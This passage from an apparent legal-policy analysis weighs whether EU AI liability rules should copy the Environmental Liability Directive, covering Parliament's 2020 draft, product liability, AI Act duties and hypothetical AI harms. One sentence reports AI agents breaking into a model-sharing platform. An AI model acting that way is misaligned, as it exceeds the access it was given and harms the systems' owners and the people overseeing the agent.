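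Compulsory financial security may deter accidents, because it makes operators assess their risks and insurers can charge safer companies less. In Italy, a group of insurers developed a safety certificate that is supposed to address the causes of 73% of cases under the directive. However, nobody has shown that certified companies, or those in the Spanish scheme, have fewer accidents.

Weak enforcement also reduces operators' incentive to take care. Suppose an authority applied the directive to one in every hundred fires like the French one, at €4 million each, and ordinary law to the rest, at just over €10,000 each. Operators would then expect to pay about €50,000 per fire for repairs, instead of the €4 million they would pay if the authority always applied the directive.

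In a 2021 resolution, the European Parliament called for the directive to become a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state and leave less room for national differences. The Commission did not announce a revision in its July 2026 evaluation. It wrote that it could not anticipate any decision to change the law, and that it would analyse specific changes only in an impact assessment after such a decision.

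## Have EU proposals on AI liability followed the directive?

None of the main EU proposals on AI liability follows the directive closely. The closest is a 2020 European Parliament resolution, which divides AI systems into two tiers much as the directive divides business activities. But the resolution concerns civil liability. It would have made operators compensate victims, and would not have let public authorities order repairs. The Commission's later proposals moved further from the directive.

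### Two tiers for AI

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) asked the European Commission to propose a regulation and supplied a complete draft. The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the Parliament's official summary.

Article 4 of the draft made the operator of a high-risk AI system strictly liable for harm the system caused. The operator could not avoid liability by showing that it had been careful, or by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. It could plead force majeure, meaning an extraordinary event outside its control.

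Parliament proposed an annex listing every high-risk system, which the Commission would review at least every six months, but left the list blank. It also wanted strict liability for a system that nobody had yet assessed if it repeatedly caused serious harm. The directive has no such mechanism, so an activity missing from its Annex III remains subject to fault-based liability however often it causes damage, unless national law is stricter.

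Article 8 of the draft applied fault-based liability to all other AI systems but presumed that the operator was at fault. To avoid paying, an operator would normally have had to prove that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the updates.

| Point | The directive | Parliament's 2020 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Activities listed in Annex III | AI systems listed in an annex |
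| Fault-based liability | Other occupational activities, for damage to species and habitats only | All other AI systems, with a presumption of fault |
| Protected interests | Protected species and habitats, water and land | Life, health, property, and serious immaterial harm that causes economic loss |
| Who enforces it | A public authority | The injured person, in court |
| What the operator owes | Prevention and repair | Compensation |
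| Cap | No general cap | For high-risk systems, €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other harm |
| Financial security | Member states decide | Compulsory insurance for high-risk systems |

Compulsory insurance would have reduced the problem of insolvent operators, but only up to the caps, which all the victims of one incident would have shared. If a high-risk AI system that controls a district's heating burst the pipes in 100 homes and did €50,000 of damage to each, the total loss would be €5 million, but the operator would owe only €1 million, or €10,000 per home. For exceptional cases like this, Parliament suggested that member states set up temporary compensation funds.

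The draft covered two kinds of operator. A frontend operator benefits from using the system and has some control over its risks, as a hospital does with a diagnostic system. A backend operator continuously defines the system's features and provides data and support, as the hospital's software supplier might. A victim could have claimed the full amount from either, and whichever paid could have recovered a share from the other. Like the protocol's wide definition of operator, this could have made companies far from the scene of the harm liable. However, a backend operator that counted as a producer would usually have been covered by product liability law instead.

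Parliament did not name the directive in the resolution. It compared the operator to a car owner, and it took EU motor insurance law into account when it called for compulsory cover. It also noted that many national laws already impose strict liability for cars, hazardous activities and animals. The two tiers probably come from that older tradition, so the similar structure is weak evidence that Parliament copied the directive.

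The draft also did little to address harm to society as a whole. The Commission would have considered such harm when deciding whether a system was high-risk, but the operator would have paid only for harm to particular people and organisations. If an AI system damaged trust in elections, its operator might have been placed in the stricter tier but owed nothing for that damage.

### The turn to producers

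In September 2022, the Commission chose a different approach. Its proposed AI Liability Directive would have kept each country's fault-based rules but made them easier for victims to use. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the proposal, courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presumed a causal link unless the defendant disproved it. But a person wrongly rejected by a recruitment system, for example, would generally have had to show that the company had breached a duty of care before the court could presume causation.

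The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of technology, quotes the Commission's reasons for not proposing strict liability in its *FLI Position Paper on AI Liability* (2022). The Commission said that national legal traditions differed and that AI products that could endanger the public at large were "not yet widely available on the market". The second reason has weakened. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

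In February 2025, the Commission said it would probably withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). Parliament's consumer protection committee called the law premature and unnecessary that May, and the Commission formally withdrew it in October.

The Commission's other 2022 proposal, a revision of the 1985 Product Liability Directive, did become law. The directive makes producers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new version into national law, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will then be liable without fault if the agent harms people, but not if the agent loses their money, so a customer whose bank supplies an agent that makes a disastrous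 investment will have to rely on other law.

### Producers or operators?

The argument for holding producers liable is that they have more control over how safe a system is. The owner of a driverless car cannot make it brake sooner, but the manufacturer can, by improving the software in every car it has sold. Making the owner strictly liable would therefore not make the car any safer. It might persuade the owner to use the car less, but the manufacturer could achieve the same with a charge for each journey that includes the expected cost of accidents. On this view, Parliament's comparison with a car owner fails for the most autonomous systems, because their owners have so little influence over how the systems behave.

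Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, returned to operator liability. It recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, borne by the single operator who controls the system and benefits from it economically. Bertolini found no evidence that product liability makes producers invest more in safety, and credited safety regulation and companies' concern for their reputation instead. Product liability had also served victims poorly, since few sued and fewer won. The revised product liability law makes proof easier, but victims must still establish a defect, sometimes with the help of a presumption. Producers also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, much like the directive's state-of-the-art defence.

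If a single operator were liable, victims would know whom to sue without first working out which of several companies caused the harm. The operator could insure against the cost, build it into its prices and recover money from other companies in the supply chain.

The disagreement is mainly about what liability is for. Producer liability is better if the aim is safer systems and producers respond to the threat of paying damages, while holding a single operator liable is better if the aim is to compensate victims quickly. The positions are also closer than they look, because Bertolini would accept replacing the operator with the AI Act's categories of "provider" and "deployer", and the provider is typically the company that developed the system.

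The directive places liability on operators. The operator of a chemical works can inspect and replace its tanks, but a business that rents access to an AI model often cannot examine or change the model. An AI law that copied the directive's rule without checking that the operator can control the risk could make a company liable for damage it cannot prevent.

Members of the European Parliament argued over reviving AI liability rules on 22 October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, called for a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Her model was product law, and she compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, objects that its fines can punish companies without compensating victims. The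 Commission blamed national governments for the withdrawal of the earlier proposal, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026).

### Corrective duties in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, imposes duties that companies owe to public authorities, as the directive does and the liability proposals do not. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to believe that its high-risk system breaks the act's rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Article 73 requires providers of these systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 55 places a similar reporting duty on providers of the general-purpose AI models that pose the greatest risks.

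The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explained to Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). It can now demand information and impose fines. Stanciuc reports that the AI omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed a core part of the act. The delay covers the rules for high-risk systems, so those rules have little practical effect yet.

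Even in full force, these duties concern the AI system, not the damage it has done. If a faulty system deletes a hospital's records, the provider must fix or withdraw the system and report the incident, but Article 20 does not require the provider to restore the records. An equivalent environmental law would require the chemical works to mend its leaking tank but not to clean up the wetland it polluted.

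### Environmental law as an explicit model

In *Beyond the individual* (2021), Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, explicitly took environmental law as a model for governing AI. The paper addresses societal harm, which is harm to an interest of society as a whole that is more than the sum of harms to individuals.

One of her examples is the use of personal data to manipulate voters. A targeted voter may never notice the manipulation, may find the personal harm too small to justify a lawsuit, or may have agreed to share the data in return for a service. The election result also affects people who were not targeted. Pollution can be similar. It may take years to show, can build up from acts that each do little harm, and often leaves no single victim with enough reason to sue.

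Smuha drew three lessons for AI:

- Developers and users of AI that could harm society should assess its effects on democracy and the rule of law in advance, and publish the assessment. In some cases, the public should be able to comment, as with environmental impact assessments.
- A public agency should monitor AI's effects on society, as the European Environment Agency monitors the state of the environment.
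- Members of the public should have rights to information about the AI that public authorities use, to comment on planned projects, and to challenge unlawful public decisions in court without proving that they suffered harm.

None of these measures makes a company repair damage or pay for it. The rights come from the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information, decisions and courts. They resemble the directive's rule that environmental groups can request action, but a request under that rule can lead to a repair order against an operator. Smuha's proposal is therefore evidence that environmental law can inspire AI policy, but it is not an argument for the directive's liability scheme.

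Smuha also warned that AI's societal harms are harder to measure than an oil spill or air pollution. She suggested breaking an abstract interest into concrete parts, as the World Justice Project does to compare countries in its Rule of Law Index. This would help a monitoring agency more than an authority trying to establish liability, because a falling score could show that a country's courts were working less well, but not that a particular AI system was responsible.

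In its response to the proposed AI Liability Directive, the Future of Life Institute called for an EU-wide definition of damages that would include societal harms, such as manipulation at scale and election interference. It also recommended strict liability for high-risk and general-purpose AI systems. It did not explain who would sue on society's behalf, how a court would put a value on a manipulated election, or who would receive the compensation.

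The directive settles these questions for damage to nature by having a public authority order repair. How well that would work for AI depends heavily on the kind of harm, as two invented cases show.

### A corrupted land register

Suppose a company that handles property sales runs an AI agent with access to a national land register. The agent misreads an instruction and changes the recorded owner of 4,000 properties. Suppose also that a law modelled on the directive lists automated changes to public registers as a hazardous activity, so the company is strictly liable.

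The authority can identify the company from the register's access logs and count the wrong entries. It can also establish the baseline condition, which is the register as it would now be if the agent had made no errors. A backup from the previous evening comes close, but if staff recorded 300 genuine sales before anyone noticed the problem, restoring the backup would erase them. The company would then have to add those sales again.

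That work is primary remediation. If the evidence behind some entries no longer exists, the authority could order complementary remediation, such as checking and digitising old records for another district. Compensatory remediation would make up for the time nobody could rely on the register. If it was unusable for ten working days of eight hours each, the public lost 80 hours of service, and the company could pay for two extra hours a day over the next 40 working days.

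A homeowner whose sale fell through would have to claim compensation under civil law. Most of the 4,000 owners might have no financial loss to claim for, even though every buyer in the country depends on an accurate register. A repair order protects that shared interest without anyone having to sue.

Insolvency or a reluctance to use the law could still defeat the scheme in practice, as with the directive.

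### A slow distortion of public debate

Suppose that ten social media platforms use recommender systems, which choose the posts each user sees. All ten systems promote posts that provoke anger, because these keep people reading. After eight years, political debate seems more hostile and false rumours spread more widely.

The scheme fails at the first step because, to decide whether significant damage has occurred, the authority would need to know what public debate would have been like without the recommender systems. There is no backup to compare against, and no country with the same elections, economy and newspapers but no recommender systems. If a wetland were polluted during a drought, the authority could at least count birds at similar sites that the chemical did not reach. People would also disagree about what to count, since one group may see a post as hostile and another may see it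 as justified protest.

Even if everyone agreed on a baseline, the scheme would fail at the next step, linking the damage to an operator. If researchers found that hostile posts had risen from 10% to 16% of political discussion and that recommender systems had caused half of the increase, the authority would still have to divide those three percentage points among ten platforms that share many of the same users and posts. It could not, so the harm would fall outside the scheme, like diffuse pollution that nobody can trace to an operator.

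Smuha calls this the problem of "many hands". It can arise among the components of one AI system, among the people in an organisation that uses it, and across a network of organisations. Parliament's 2020 draft would not have solved it either, because it made the operators of the same AI system jointly liable, and these platforms run ten separate systems.

It is also unclear what repair would involve. Deleting old posts would not undo the beliefs they helped form, and an order to restore healthy debate would let a public authority decide which opinions are healthy.

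The same technology could cause harm that fits the scheme better. Suppose one platform changed its ranking formula two weeks before an election but kept a random tenth of its users on the old one. Investigators would have a single operator to examine and could compare the two groups to estimate how the new formula changed the posts people saw. Repair would still be difficult, because restoring the old formula would not change votes already cast.
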